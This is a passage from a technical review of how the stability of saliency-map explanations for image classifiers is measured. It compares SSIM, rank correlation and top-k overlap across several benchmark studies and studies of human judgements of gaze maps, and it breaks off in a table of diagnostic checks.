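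They measured stability by adding Gaussian noise that did not change the label and computing SSIM between the two maps, so they tested random changes and did not search for the most damaging one. SSIM was lowest for ordinary training, higher for adversarial training, and higher again with the filter, especially on ImageNette and at moderate to high noise levels. Mean and median filters also raised SSIM.

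The result was different for a second measure, relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's class scores. Lower values are better. For gradient maps on Fashion MNIST, it worsened from 11.0 with ordinary training to 13.1 with adversarial training, and the filter brought it back only to 11.8. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between two kinds of stability.

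Sparsity could explain both results. Adversarial training concentrated the saliency in fewer pixels, which leaves more of the map faint enough for SSIM's stabilising constants to raise the score. Relative output stability divides each pixel's change by its original score, so tiny changes to near-zero pixel scores can make the stability result much worse. The study doesn't separate these effects from real changes in stability.

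Smoothing alone could also raise SSIM. In the earlier model with equal parts pattern and noise, SSIM is about 0.5 and Spearman correlation is 0.48. If the pattern is broad, averaging each map over 3 × 3 pixels cuts the noise variance to a ninth, so the shared pattern accounts for more of the variation in each map. This raises SSIM to 0.9 and Spearman correlation to 0.89 without any retraining.

If saliency maps share a broad hot spot but have faint, unrelated backgrounds, SSIM can rise even when their patterns agree no better. If averaging reduces the background's standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.01, its local SSIM rises from 0.33 to 0.82, while the expected Spearman correlation within it stays at 0. Reporting rank correlation alongside SSIM would therefore help to show whether the filter uncovered a stable pattern or only reduced the background's variation, but Bhusal and colleagues report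 neither rank correlation nor top-k overlap.

They also don't test the filter without adversarial training, which would show its effect alone. A simpler control would be to blur the finished maps of the adversarially trained network. If that raised SSIM as much as the built-in filter did, the gain would not be evidence that the network had learned to respond more stably.

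## Tests with ordinary image changes and retrained networks

Most saliency maps are never attacked. Images change because someone tilts a camera, a sensor adds noise or software compresses a file, and networks change because engineers retrain them. Experiments with such changes show how stable the maps are in normal use. A few also report several similarity scores for the same maps, so we can see whether the scores disagree when the changes weren't designed to make them disagree.

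### A benchmark with three scores

The most direct comparison is the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), a 2026 benchmark. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that takes gradients at randomly sampled points. They tested these methods on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and on ViT-B/16, a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates all of them to one another.

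The images came from ImageNet (40,000), CIFAR-10 (10,000, enlarged from 32 × 32 pixels) and COCO (up to 30,000 everyday scenes, often with several objects). Each image underwent five fixed changes: a 15° rotation, a sideways shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and JPEG compression at quality 40. If the predicted class stayed the same, the saliency maps from before and after the change were compared using SSIM, Spearman correlation and the Jaccard index for the top 100 values.

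These are the ImageNet averages over all networks and changes. The raw correlations are calculated from the printed ones.

| Method | SSIM | Spearman as printed | Raw Spearman | Top-100 Jaccard | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
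| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

### Undoing the rescaling

The paper's "Spearman" column contains correlations rescaled as $(\rho+1)/2$, although the paper discusses them as raw correlations. This follows from the composite score, which averages the rescaled correlation with the other two scores. For LIME, (0.342 + 0.582 + 0.072)/3 is 0.332, which matches the printed composite. If 0.582 were the raw correlation, its rescaled value would be 0.791 and the composite would be 0.402. The other rows also fit, apart from small mismatches for LIME on CIFAR-10 and COCO, where the text marks LIME's SSIM and Spearman values as estimates.

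The results look quite different on the raw scale. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.16 means two randomly chosen pixels keep their order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 57% for Integrated Gradients and 89% for Grad-CAM.

LIME scores 0.34 on SSIM and 0.58 on Spearman correlation, which is rescaled so that chance is 0.5. Its ranking is therefore barely preserved, and its raw correlation is lower than its SSIM. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar instead conclude from these scores that LIME's regions move while the ranking of their importance is comparatively well preserved.

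The gap between SSIM and Spearman correlation is much wider for Integrated Gradients (SSIM 0.71, correlation 0.21) than for LIME, and slightly wider still for GradientSHAP, although the paper also calls this gap unique to LIME. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP mostly lose the order of importance, which the paper describes as preserved, and their top pixels are unstable too. On COCO, the raw correlations are 0.16 for Integrated Gradients and 0.11 for both GradientSHAP and LIME. On CIFAR-10 they are somewhat higher, at 0.40, 0.29 and 0.25 respectively.

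### High SSIM with a scrambled ranking

Backgrounds with little variation could explain the high SSIM of Integrated Gradients. Its maps often have a few strong scores of both signs and many weak ones. Min-max normalisation squeezes the weak scores together near the middle of the scale. Two unrelated backgrounds reach an SSIM of 0.706 under the noise formula given earlier if their standard deviation is about 1.4% of the scale.

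Padding at the edges of the maps may raise the structural similarity score slightly. FASS pads each map by five pixels before sliding the 11 × 11 window over it. If the padding is filled with zeros, the default in PyTorch, which the benchmark uses, both maps get the same artificial step from mid-scale to zero along the border. The 8.7% of windows that touch the padding would then score close to 1 whatever the explanations look like.

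Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar didn't test either idea, but the composite scores in their supplement contain a hint. After the 15° rotation, the composite for Integrated Gradients on ImageNet averages 0.479, so its three components add up to 1.44. Hardly any pixels in a grainy map still line up with their counterparts after a rotation. If the ranks are therefore unrelated (0.5 on the rescaled scale) and the top pixels don't overlap, SSIM has to be 0.94, which would be hard to explain without quiet backgrounds. If SSIM was lower, the ranks must have agreed better than one would expect from misaligned grain.

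A simple, direct test would be to compute SSIM between the Integrated Gradients maps of two different photographs. If they also score about 0.7, then 0.706 is no evidence of stability. Another would be to repeat the original comparison with a much smaller $C_2$. If SSIM stays at 0.7, the quiet-background explanation is wrong.

### Flat segments and the top 100

The top-100 score for LIME depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties, because a typical segment has about 1,500 tied values across the three colour channels. Two identical LIME maps would have an expected Jaccard index of only 0.03 if the routine broke ties at random, but 1 if it always broke them in the same order. The reported 0.072 is impossible to interpret without knowing which method the routine used.

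A fixed order doesn't solve the problem, because the selected pixels would all come from the top few rows of the segment. If noise or compression moved the segment's upper edge, the selection would move too, even if LIME gave the segment the same weight as before.

Ties can also produce rank correlation between unrelated maps. Many versions of LIME fit a sparse linear model, which gives a large share $z$ of the image a score of exactly zero. Suppose two unrelated maps both have their zeros in the middle of the ranking, and the sort leaves those zeros in reading order. Pixels that are zero in both maps then get similar ranks, and the correlation is about $z^4$. With 63% zeros it would be 0.16, the same as LIME's average on ImageNet. The paper doesn't report how many of LIME's scores were zero.

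LIME's explanations can also vary for two reasons unrelated to the network. LIME samples randomly, and if the program segments the altered image again, the patches change shape. Running LIME twice on the same image, and once on the altered image with the original segments, would separate these effects from a real change in the explanation.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar attribute Grad-CAM's Jaccard index of 0.314 to variation at the boundaries of the highlighted regions, but the 100 values compared are too few to reach a boundary. If the program copies each score into three channels, those values cover about 34 locations, a spot some seven pixels wide at the tip of the highest peak. The bilinear interpolation that enlarges the grid can't create a peak between two cell centres, so with a 7 × 7 grid the tip either stays where it is or jumps at least 32 pixels. An average of 0.314 could mean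 that a third of the pairs kept the same tip and the others jumped, or that most kept their peak but its tip changed shape.

### Rotated images and maps that stay put

When an image rotates, a good saliency map should rotate with it. Comparing the two maps fairly requires undoing the rotation on the second map, a step called realignment. FASS notes that rotation and translation break the alignment between the maps but describes no realignment step.

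Without realignment, a saliency map that correctly follows the image can score worse than one that doesn't. If the image shifts by 20 pixels and the map shifts with it, the seven-pixel tip of a Grad-CAM peak no longer overlaps its old position, and the Jaccard index is 0. A map that stayed in the same place in the frame would score 1. A rotation by 15° moves a point 50 pixels from the centre by 13 pixels, which also reduces the index to 0 for a map that follows the image. Rank correlation falls less for smooth maps, as the shifted blob showed, but drops to about 0 for grainy ones.

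This weakens one of the benchmark's main conclusions, that geometric changes destabilise explanations more than changes in colour or noise do, because misalignment alone would produce that pattern. The pattern is also less consistent than the paper claims. In Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's supplement, the average composite for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 is 0.44 after rotation and 0.42 after noise. For LIME on COCO, it is 0.43 after rotation and 0.42 after noise.

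In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) flipped images, shifted them by up to 32 pixels and rotated them by up to 135°, then realigned each saliency map by reversing the change before computing SSIM. The size of the rotation or shift hardly affected their overall results, but stronger changes in colour or sharpness did. This is what one would expect if much of the apparent damage from rotation is misalignment.

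Realignment also has limits. A 15° rotation pushes about 10% of a square image out of the frame and leaves black corners, so a fair score should cover only the area that both maps share. Rotating a grainy map back also blurs it. A 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid can't reproduce a 20-pixel shift exactly, because its peak can only stay in place or move by 32 pixels. After realignment, the peak is therefore off by 20 or 12 pixels. For a tip seven pixels wide, the top-100 overlap would be 0 even if the method were as accurate as its grid allows.

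### Three changes with almost no data

For all four networks, less than 0.1% of the ImageNet pairs passed the filter for an unchanged class after the shift, the brighter exposure or JPEG compression. The pass rate was 70 to 73% after noise and 36 to 68% after rotation.

The low figures are hard to believe. A network that picked one of 1,000 classes at random would give both images in a pair the same class 0.1% of the time. On COCO, where the networks choose among 80 classes, random picks would match in 1.25% of pairs, but the predicted class stayed the same in fewer than 0.1% of pairs after the shift or the brightness change.

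We can also compare the filter with the networks' accuracy. All four classify roughly three-quarters or more of standard ImageNet photographs correctly. An image that a network classifies correctly both before and after a change keeps its class. So if almost no image keeps its class, the network can be right on at most about a quarter of the compressed or shifted copies. That would be surprising, because these networks' training normally includes randomly cropped images and the shift moves the picture by only 9% of its width.

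Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that black borders, saturated pixels and compression artefacts disrupt the networks more than noise does. A fault in the pipeline seems at least as likely. Measuring the networks' accuracy on the same altered images would test their suggestion.

The number of surviving pairs doesn't match the 0.1% figure either. According to the paper, every combination of method, network, images and change had at least 553 pairs, but 0.1% of 40,000 images is 40, and 0.1% of 10,000 is 10.

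There is a separate reason to doubt the filter on COCO. The networks had learned ImageNet's classes, so the researchers replaced the last layer with one that has 80 outputs, but did not fine-tune on COCO images. Unless they trained the new layer in some way the paper doesn't mention, its class scores are arbitrary combinations of features, and the saliency maps explain those scores.

### Averages that do not match

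The main text gives Grad-CAM an average composite of 0.722 on ImageNet, which is below all the averages it reports for individual networks, from 0.790 for ResNet-50 to 0.829 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. An average can't be lower than every value it summarises. The 20 Grad-CAM scores in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's supplement have a mean of 0.811, and weighting by the number of surviving pairs would raise it further. LIME has the same problem, with an ImageNet average of 0.332 but a lowest single score of 0.340. All 20 of those scores have a zero in the third decimal place, so they may be rounded or estimated.

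The table below compares the printed composites with means calculated from the supplement, first over all five changes and then over rotation and noise, the only two with plenty of pairs.

| Images | Basis | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | main table | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| | all five | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| | rotation and noise | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
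| CIFAR-10 | main table | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| | all five | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| | rotation and noise | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| COCO | main table | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| | all five | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| | rotation and noise | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.43 |

Grad-CAM ranks first on every basis, whichever table is right. LIME is usually last, but it ranks ahead of GradientSHAP on COCO when all five changes are included. The order of the image collections is less reliable. For Integrated Gradients, CIFAR-10 ranks well above ImageNet in the main table but below it when only rotation and noise are included.

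The retention figures have a similar problem. The paper reports that 63.3% of pairs kept their class on ImageNet, 28.9% on COCO and 11.5% on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet figure covers only rotation and noise, while the other two cover all five changes. With only rotation and noise, COCO's retention is 67%, higher than ImageNet's.

The version that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar published through a workshop on explainable computer vision has the same results tables and conclusions, so it doesn't resolve these discrepancies. Because the supplement breaks down only the composite, not its three components, the discrepancies also leave the ImageNet values for SSIM, Spearman and Jaccard uncertain. According to the paper, its public code repository includes the component scores for each image. One could use those scores to recalculate the averages and count how often SSIM and Spearman disagree about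 a single pair, which averages can't show.

### When SSIM and Spearman give similar results

*COSE* seems to contradict all this, because it found that SSIM and Spearman lead to very similar results. Daroya and colleagues trained convolutional and transformer networks on five image collections and compared seven attribution methods. Consistency, $c$, is the average SSIM between realigned maps when the predicted class stays the same. Sensitivity, $s$, is the average of 1 − SSIM when the class changes, either because of the image or because the map comes from an earlier stage of the network's training. COSE is their harmonic mean:

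$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2cs}{c+s}$$

Daroya and colleagues repeat the calculation with Spearman correlation in their supplement. BlurIG and Guided IG are versions of Integrated Gradients that use a different path to the image. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights.

| Method | COSE with SSIM | COSE with Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.7% | 77.8% |
| BlurIG | 63.2% | 62.9% |
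| Integrated Gradients | 61.3% | 59.6% |
| LIME | 60.1% | 66.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| Guided IG | 54.7% | 56.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.6% | 56.4% |

For five methods, the two versions are within two percentage points of each other. But Grad-CAM gains 13 points with Spearman, which widens its lead from 1.4 points to 11, and LIME rises from fourth place to second. "Very similar" is a fair description of most of the scores and of which method wins, but not of the results for Grad-CAM and LIME.

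Even when COSE is almost the same with SSIM and Spearman correlation, the two scores can disagree about individual pairs of maps, because the harmonic mean can hide a large difference. Suppose the average SSIM is 0.8 when the class stays the same and 0.5 when it changes, so $c$ is 0.8 and $s$ is 0.5. If Spearman correlation is 0.3 lower in both cases, $c$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.8. COSE is 61.5% with either score, although the explanations look stable by SSIM and mediocre by Spearman. Integrated Gradients could therefore have almost the same COSE with both scores and still show the wide split in FASS.

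SSIM and Spearman correlation should agree on some maps. If the saliency values are roughly normally distributed, vary strongly inside every window, and have the same correlation $r$ everywhere between the two maps, then SSIM is close to $r$ and Spearman correlation is only slightly lower. Such maps have no outliers to distort the scale and no areas of little variation where $C_2$ dominates. The two measures also agree when the maps have hardly changed, since both are then near 1. Grad-CAM's averages in FASS, 0.89 and 0.93, may reflect real agreement of this kind. However, averages over many pairs can also agree because SSIM is too high on some pairs and Spearman correlation is too high on others.

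It is also unclear which SSIM constants *COSE* used. Daroya and colleagues print $C_1$ = 0.01 and $C_2$ = 0.03 instead of the squares of these numbers, which would make $C_2$ 33 times its usual value. Two unrelated patches with equal means and a standard deviation of 0.1 would then have an SSIM of 0.6 rather than 0.04. The code probably used the usual constants, because one SmoothGrad map in the supplement has a consistency of only 0.12 after the image is turned upside down. With the printed constants and equal means, unrelated scores would need a standard deviation of 0.33 to get that low, which is more than they would have if they were spread evenly over the whole scale.

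In the supplement, Daroya and colleagues also check whether SSIM between the maps before and after an image change rises with the network's accuracy on the changed images. The relationship was weak but positive for Grad-CAM and LIME, absent for Integrated Gradients (a correlation of −0.01) and negative for SmoothGrad. They treat this as a difference between the methods. Without the same plot for Spearman, we can't tell whether the similarity of Integrated Gradients maps is unrelated to the network's accuracy or whether SSIM doesn't capture the relationship.

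### Ranking segments instead of pixels

Ranking larger regions avoids some of the problems with ranking pixels. In *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025) studied Grad-CAM and five related methods under noise, blur, JPEG compression and attacks. They divided each original image into segments, kept the same segments for the altered copy, and ranked them by average saliency. This prevents the patches from changing shape between the two images, but it also hides any movement within a segment.

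To compare the two rankings, they used rank-biased overlap (RBO). With $A_d$ for the share of the top $d$ segments that both rankings have in common,

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

They set $p$ to 0.9, which puts 86% of the weight on the first ten ranks, although they describe the weights as nearly uniform across the segments. RBO is therefore closer to a top-k overlap than to a correlation of the whole ranking, unless an image has only a few segments.

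Their robustness score is the median RBO when the predicted class stays the same, multiplied by the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for using RBO to predict whether the class has changed. An AUC of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the score under Gaussian noise was 0.419 for Grad-CAM++, 0.374 for Grad-CAM and 0.215 for EigenCAM, a method that ignores the predicted class.

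They repeated part of the analysis with Kendall's $\tau$ and Spearman's $\rho$ and report almost perfect agreement on the order of the six methods. In their scores, the top three are always Grad-CAM++, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, but the order of the bottom three depends on the measure. Because all three measures start from the same ranked segments, their agreement can't show whether SSIM or a top-pixel overlap would have given the same order.

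*COSE* reverses the order of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scores higher in all five collections, usually by more than 15 points. The studies differ in several ways, but how they score changes in the maps could be enough to explain the reversal. A method whose maps change slightly when the class changes, and even less otherwise, can come first in one study and last in the other. Suppose a method's maps have a similarity of 0.95 whenever the class stays the same and 0.93 whenever it changes. This small difference predicts the class change perfectly, so the AUC is 1 and the robustness score is 0.95. In *COSE*, the sensitivity would be 0.07 and the overall score 13%.

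The study's results on noise strength deserve less trust. Sarkar and colleagues report scores for low, medium and high levels of each change, but the medium and high scores are identical to three decimals for every method and type of change, including JPEG compression at quality 50 and quality 10. They also list three levels of Poisson noise, which has no adjustable strength in their settings.

### Medical images

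In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on eight networks and three collections of medical images. They used an attack and three kinds of naturally occurring damage: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise.

They compared the maps with SSIM, with the $\ell_2$ distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel scores), and with a new measure of whether important regions are close together. They argue that SSIM and the $\ell_2$ distance ignore the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which is true of the $\ell_2$ distance but not of SSIM with a sliding window.

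One group of methods clearly did best under attack. Under natural damage, the best methods depended on the score used, because some methods preserved the layout of the important regions and others preserved the individual pixel values. Researchers using only the $\ell_2$ distance would have recommended different methods to a hospital than researchers using only the regional measure.

None of the three scores is a rank correlation. If lower contrast halved every value in a map, the $\ell_2$ distance would be large even though the order of importance was unchanged. Spearman correlation would show whether the order had changed. None of the scores measures top-$k$ overlap either, although the attack works by lowering the scores of the original top $k$ pixels.

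Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar cite a 2021 radiology study by Arun and colleagues, in which the maps from several gradient-based methods varied substantially between retrained networks, and list it among the work that compares maps by SSIM. A low SSIM between maps from retrained networks can't show that the attribution method is unstable, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different signs of disease. The low score might also come from a single outlier that changed the scale of one map. Rank correlation could rule out the outlier as the cause, but not the difference between the networks.

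A high SSIM between retrained networks would be just as ambiguous. Chest X-rays share roughly the same layout, so maps for two different patients may already look alike. As in the randomisation test, an untrained network can provide a reference. In one example from Daroya and colleagues, the SSIM between maps from a network before and after training was 0.63 for LIME and 0.18 for Integrated Gradients. An SSIM of 0.65 between maps from two retrained networks on that image would be hardly any evidence of repeatability for LIME, but it would be well above the reference for Integrated Gradients.

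## Which score matches what people see

When SSIM and rank correlation disagree about two saliency maps, we could ask which score better matches how similar the maps look to people. Researchers seem to have rarely tested this for maps that explain a classifier, and the best evidence comes from a different kind of map, which predicts where people look in a picture.

### A score built for photographs

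Researchers often treat SSIM as a proxy for human visual perception. *Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* (2025) uses SSIM between saliency maps as its main measure of whether a person would see a sample of data as equivalent to the full set. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists SSIM among the specialised similarity measures for saliency maps.

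Wang and colleagues validated SSIM on people's ratings of compressed photographs. Compression leaves every object where it was, so those ratings don't show how a score should respond when a saliency map's hot spot moves, for example from a dog to the lawn. The raters also judged picture quality rather than whether two pictures mean the same thing. *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) notes that SSIM was designed to measure loss of quality in digital images, yet uses it to compare heat maps with a human reference.

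*Understanding SSIM* criticises SSIM as a measure of perception, and its synthetic test images resemble heat maps more than photographs do. SSIM can be low for nearly black images that people can barely tell apart. Most of a sparse saliency map is nearly black when displayed in grey, and the background's rise from 0.01 to 0.03 in the earlier example would be only about five grey levels out of 255. SSIM can also be too high for the mirrored ramp, although anyone can see that the bright side has moved.

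### What the display hides

How the program draws the map also affects what a viewer sees. The drawing choices below don't change the scores in the map, so they don't change the ranks of those scores.

Many programs clip a map before displaying it, so every pixel scoring above some limit gets the brightest colour. With a limit at the 99th percentile, about 500 pixels of a 224 × 224 map look equally bright. If the 100 highest pixels swap scores with the next 100, the top-100 overlap is 0 but the picture doesn't change.

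Clipping also matters in the earlier example, where a single outlier grows tenfold. Without clipping, the rest of the map goes dark, which matches the low SSIM of the min-max normalised maps. If the maps are clipped, the picture stays the same when the outlier grows, which matches the perfect Spearman correlation.

Programs also often lay the map over the photograph, which makes different maps look more alike. Suppose two unrelated grey maps have equal means and a standard deviation of 0.1, the photograph has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the program blends map and photograph equally. SSIM is then 0.04 between the bare maps but 0.81 between the overlays. A viewer can partly discount the photograph, especially if the map is in colour, so 0.81 probably overstates how similar the overlays look.

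The colours of a saliency map determine whether a viewer can see the sign of each pixel's score. Adebayo and colleagues displayed their maps both as absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative scores. If every score changes sign, the absolute-value display stays the same, but the colours in the signed display swap. Absolute-value Spearman therefore fits the absolute-value display, and signed Spearman fits the signed one. The distinction matters for their bird image, whose outline stayed visible after signed rank correlation had fallen to about zero. They used several similarity measures partly because, they wrote, quantifying human visual perception "is still an active area of research".

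### Movement of the centre of mass

Ghorbani and colleagues found that their top-k and mass-centre attacks lowered rank correlation and top-1,000 overlap by similar amounts, but to them the mass-centre attack seemed to change the look of the maps more. In an appendix, they report that the shift in the map's centre of mass correlated more strongly with the subjective perception of change than either score did.

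The evidence for this is informal. The paper reports no raters, ratings or correlation coefficient. A separate appendix shows snapshots of maps during a mass-centre attack, so readers can compare the two standard scores with what they see. The argument is also partly circular, because that attack was built to produce the largest possible shift in mass centre. The only independent observation is that the attack's maps looked the most changed.

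The centre of mass can also miss obvious changes. If a hot spot in the middle of the image splits into two that move to opposite edges, the centre stays where it was. Even a faint background makes the centre move less than the hot spot does. Suppose a 32 × 32 hot spot with a score of 1 moves 100 pixels across a 224 × 224 map. The centre of mass shifts by 50 pixels if the background is a uniform 0.02, but by only 16 if it is 0.1.

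### People comparing gaze maps

In vision research, "saliency map" also means a map that predicts where people will look. Researchers compare it with a reference map, which they make by recording people's eye movements and blurring the points where their gaze rested. In three studies, people judged how well such maps matched the reference.

In *A Data-Driven Metric for Comprehensive Evaluation of Saliency Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2015) showed people a reference map and two predictions in a rainbow colour scale, and asked which prediction was more similar to the reference. They used 300 photographs and seven models, which gave 6,300 questions. Eight of the 22 participants answered each question. At least six of the eight agreed on 72% of the questions, compared with 29% if they had all guessed, so people share some sense of similarity.

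In *A Locally Weighted Fixation Density-Based Metric*, Gide and Karam (2017) had 16 people rate 228 pairs of maps, also shown in rainbow colours, on a five-point scale. In *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2018) repeated the earlier two-way choice with 400 photographs and 16 people, who each answered all 8,400 questions. They showed the maps in grey, beside the original photograph.

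The table shows how well some common scores matched people's judgments in the two later studies. For Gide and Karam, it gives the Spearman correlation between the score and the average rating. For Xia and colleagues, it gives the share of people's choices that the score predicted on 50 test images, giving more weight to choices with clearer majorities. Guessing would get 50% on this second measure.

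| Score | How it works | Gide and Karam | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | standardises the map, then averages its scores at the points people looked at | 0.76 | 57.9% |
| CC | Pearson correlation between the two maps | 0.75 | 55.9% |
| SIM | scales both maps to sum to 1, then adds up the lower score at each pixel | 0.59 | 50.9% |
| AUC | how often a point people looked at outranks another pixel | 0.59 | 56.5% |
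| Shuffled AUC | the same, but against points people looked at in other images | 0.55 | 71.6% |
| EMD (earth mover's distance) | the least movement of saliency, as amount times distance, that turns one map into the other | 0.45 | 47.9% |

In the 2015 study, NSS matched people's judgments best, on 82.7% of the questions with a clear majority, followed by CC and SIM. Shuffled AUC did poorly in that study but was the best of the existing scores in 2018, when NSS and CC were not far above guessing.

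The new display may explain part of this reversal. Xia and colleagues used histogram equalisation, which spreads the scores evenly over the grey scale. This in effect replaces each score with its rank, so the Pearson correlation between two displayed maps is roughly the Spearman correlation between the originals. The earlier pair of maps had the same 2% hot spot but reversed backgrounds. In an ordinary display, they look almost identical if the background is faint enough. After equalisation, the background takes up 98% of the grey scale, and outside the hot spot one map looks like a negative of the other.

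However, ordinary AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, and it did no better than NSS. The 2018 study also had different participants, showed the photograph, and included questions without a clear majority, so we can't tell from it how much of the reversal came from the display.

In both studies that asked for reasons, people said they looked first at whether the most salient regions overlapped. They also preferred compact regions and a clean background. Neither study tested SSIM, Spearman correlation between whole maps, or top-k overlap, which these reasons seem to favor. (SIM is unrelated to SSIM.) Gide and Karam told their raters to attend to the location of the peaks and to false alarms in non-salient regions, so we can't infer from their ratings what people would have noticed unprompted.

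The EMD results also count somewhat against the centre-of-mass observation. If both maps sum to 1, the centre can't shift further than the EMD, so the shift is a cruder measure of how far the mass moves. Yet EMD was one of the poorest matches to people's judgements in the 2015 study and in both columns of the table. The observation could still hold for attacked maps, because gaze models may rarely produce the large, clean displacements of a mass-centre attack.

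People's judgements are also an imperfect standard, because people can prefer a map that contains no information about the image. One of the seven "models" in the 2015 study was the average gaze map of the whole collection, the same for every photograph. People chose it over a real prediction in 35% of its comparisons.

### When gaze scores agree with one another

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared eight scores with one another, without human ratings of the maps. They used each score to rank the gaze models on a public benchmark of 300 photographs, then correlated the rankings. NSS, CC, AUC, EMD and SIM gave similar orders, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.98. Shuffled AUC gave a different order, and so did two scores from information theory, Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and information gain. The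 paper is inconsistent about SIM, which it also lists among the scores that rank models differently.

Much of the disagreement came from the maps' centre bias, blur and scale. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a blob in the centre predicts gaze fairly well for any photograph. Most of the scores reward a central blob, but shuffled AUC penalises it. Blur matters most for SIM, which reaches its maximum only if the prediction is exactly as blurred as the reference. Bylinskii and colleagues report that the scores agree much better once the models have been adjusted for all three properties.

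Two of their baselines show how blur and centre bias can make CC and SIM disagree. One was a plain central blob, and the other was a single person's gaze map, compared with everyone else's. The gaze map scored higher on CC (0.53 against 0.38), but the blob scored higher on SIM (0.45 against 0.38). This is because one person's map is sparse, and SIM penalises the gaps heavily.

They also ran a test closer to one of stability, in which they damaged the reference maps. They set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero and measured how far each score fell towards its chance level. EMD fell 2% of the way to chance, CC 15%, AUC 17%, NSS 19% and SIM 33%. KL fell 122%, to worse than chance, because it penalizes zeros where the reference has saliency. Top-k overlap would have been about 0.75. Scores that rank whole models in nearly the same order can therefore differ widely on a single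 pair of maps.

These maps all predict human gaze rather than explain a classifier, so the results transfer only in part. The reference maps are smooth and never negative, like most Grad-CAM maps, whereas gradient maps are grainy and often have both positive and negative values. The warnings about blur and centre bias should still apply, since both affect any comparison of pixel values. The ranking of the scores by how well they matched people's judgements may not hold for classifier explanations, particularly as it changed between two studies of gaze maps.

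Other researchers use gaze maps to judge the explanations themselves. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023) used Pearson correlation and SIM to compare explanation maps for 50 photographs with maps of where people looked. They call this agreement plausibility and keep it separate from correctness, because a correct explanation of a biased network will look implausible. *There is More to Attention* (2025) argues that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria, since explanations are meant for people. That would be a mistake when judging stability, because two maps can each have a correlation of 0.7 with the same gaze map and a correlation of about 0 with each other. An explanation could therefore change almost completely while its plausibility stayed the same.

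### Looking alike and leading to the same decision

Even a score that matched human vision perfectly might not predict whether two maps would lead someone to the same decision. Suppose two maps of a chest X-ray have the same bright spot on the lung, and the second also has a faint spot on the hospital's text marker in the corner. Most people would probably call them similar, but an engineer checking whether the network relies on the marker would accept the network after seeing the first map and retrain it after seeing the second. Conversely, a grainy map and a smooth one look very different, but if both cover the dog in a photo, both support the conclusion that the network used the dog.

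People's impressions of a map are also a poor guide to what they learn from it. *Why do These Match?* (2019) asked people to guess which pair of images a network considered the better match. On one collection, saliency maps lowered their accuracy from 66.0% to 56.7%, although every participant called the maps helpful. On a second collection, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 53.8%, and 87.5% found the maps helpful. These networks compared images rather than classifying them, but the results are a reason to measure people's decisions directly instead of asking whether the maps helped.

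Practitioners seem to lack a reliable way to handle conflicting explanations. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they ran into such conflicts in their daily work. An online study then found no principled approach in how data scientists resolve them. Those conflicts were between different methods explaining the same prediction, not between maps made before and after a small change.

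A more direct experiment would show one map from a pair to one group and the other map to a second group, then ask each participant for a decision, such as where to take a biopsy or whether to trust the network. Researchers could then check whether SSIM, Spearman correlation or top-k overlap best predicts when the two groups decide differently. Some people would disagree even about identical maps, so a third group would have to see the same map as the first to measure this baseline disagreement.

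## How to interpret a split result

No score has a proven link to what people see or decide, so the practical way to interpret a split result is to list its possible causes and rule them out. The pattern of scores narrows the list, but every pattern has at least two possible causes. In the table below, "high" means well above the score that unrelated maps from the same attribution method get, and "low" means close to that level or below it.

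| Pattern | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High Spearman, low top-k overlap | The top pixels traded places with pixels ranked just below them; many pixels tie at the cutoff; a small hot spot moved | Count the pixels tied with the k-th score, then raise k. After a reshuffle among the leaders, the overlap recovers quickly |
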